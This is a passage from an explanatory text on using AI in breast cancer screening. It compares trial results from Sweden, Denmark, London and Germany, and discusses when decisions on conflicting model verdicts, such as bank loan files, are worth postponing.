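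Arbitration also couldn't help when neither reader recommended a recall. For about 250 of the 723 women with cancer, the first reader and the AI had agreed that no recall was needed. With two human readers, the number was about 320. Some of these decisions may not have been mistakes, because the cancer may not have been visible yet. The study could count these cancers only because it followed up women whom both readers had cleared.

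#### When the AI decides who reads

Other programmes use AI to allocate images to human readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial that used AI to send low- and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and to support the radiologists' decisions. This resembles dividing fact-checking cases by the AI's confidence, except that a person still sees every image.

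The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives MASAI's final results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the results for Denmark's national programme, which wasn't a randomised trial. The table compares both sets of results with the London study's.

| | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | Recalls | Reading work |
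|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI): AI chooses one or two readers | 6.4 and 5.0 | No clear change | 44% less |
| Denmark: AI assists double reading | 8.2 and 7.0 | 20.5% fewer | 33.5% less |
| London: AI replaces the second reader | 7.8 and 7.6 | No clear change | About 40% less |

In a German study of 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalls were about the same. These gains would matter less if the extra cancers would never have caused harm. MASAI's follow-up offers some reassurance, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Women in the AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers (those that appear between a normal result and the next screening), although that difference could be due to chance.

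The results depend partly on how a programme uses the software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reviewed six comparisons and found that recalls fell by 20% in one programme and rose by 13% in another. It attributes the differences to where each programme set its threshold for triage and how it resolved disagreements. Programmes also partly control how much reading time they save, because they can send more or fewer images to a single reader.

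An AI that wrongly flags too many healthy people can also affect the person who reads after it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, whose sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, the second reader made the final decision. That decision was right in 85.0% of cases when a radiologist had read first and 80.8% when an AI had. Second readers also missed more cancers after the AI (14.8% against 9.3%). The AI had wrongly flagged 28.5% of healthy women, compared with 15.5% for the average radiologist, and the second readers did not make up for this weaker first reading.

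### Withholding a decision

The officer can also postpone the decision when the verdicts conflict, but this makes sense only if someone could still find out which of them to believe. In the earlier example, a phone call that revealed which of three models was right was worth up to about €1,330 on average. The officer should hold the file if the call and the delay together cost the bank and the applicant less than that.

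A recall in breast screening is a decision of this kind. The reader asks the woman to come back for tests rather than diagnosing cancer. In the London study, about one in five of the women recalled in the AI group had cancer or developed it during the follow-up. The other four in five went through the worry and the tests without having cancer. Programmes accept this because the tests are informative, and they monitor the recall rate so that it doesn't drift upwards.

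A bank that puts files on hold may have no such count. If an applicant needs the money by Friday to buy a flat and hears nothing until Monday, the delay is in effect a refusal, but no record shows it. The bank therefore needs a deadline for each file, a named person to obtain the missing fact, and a rule for what happens if that person doesn't. If unresolved files lapse into refusals, the bank has adopted a rule that refusal always takes precedence, perhaps without intending to.

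Postponing every case on which the models disagree would also be impractical with three models like those in the illustration, because nearly half of all applicants would have to wait. The delays might also affect some groups more than others. In the data on violent crime that Marx and colleagues analysed, ambiguity was about twice as high for African-American defendants as for white defendants. If disagreements between a court's models followed the same pattern, postponing all of those cases would make African-American defendants wait about twice as often as white defendants, some of them in jail.

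Some decisions can't wait. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds between the first instruction to climb and the collision, and staying at the same height would also have been a choice.
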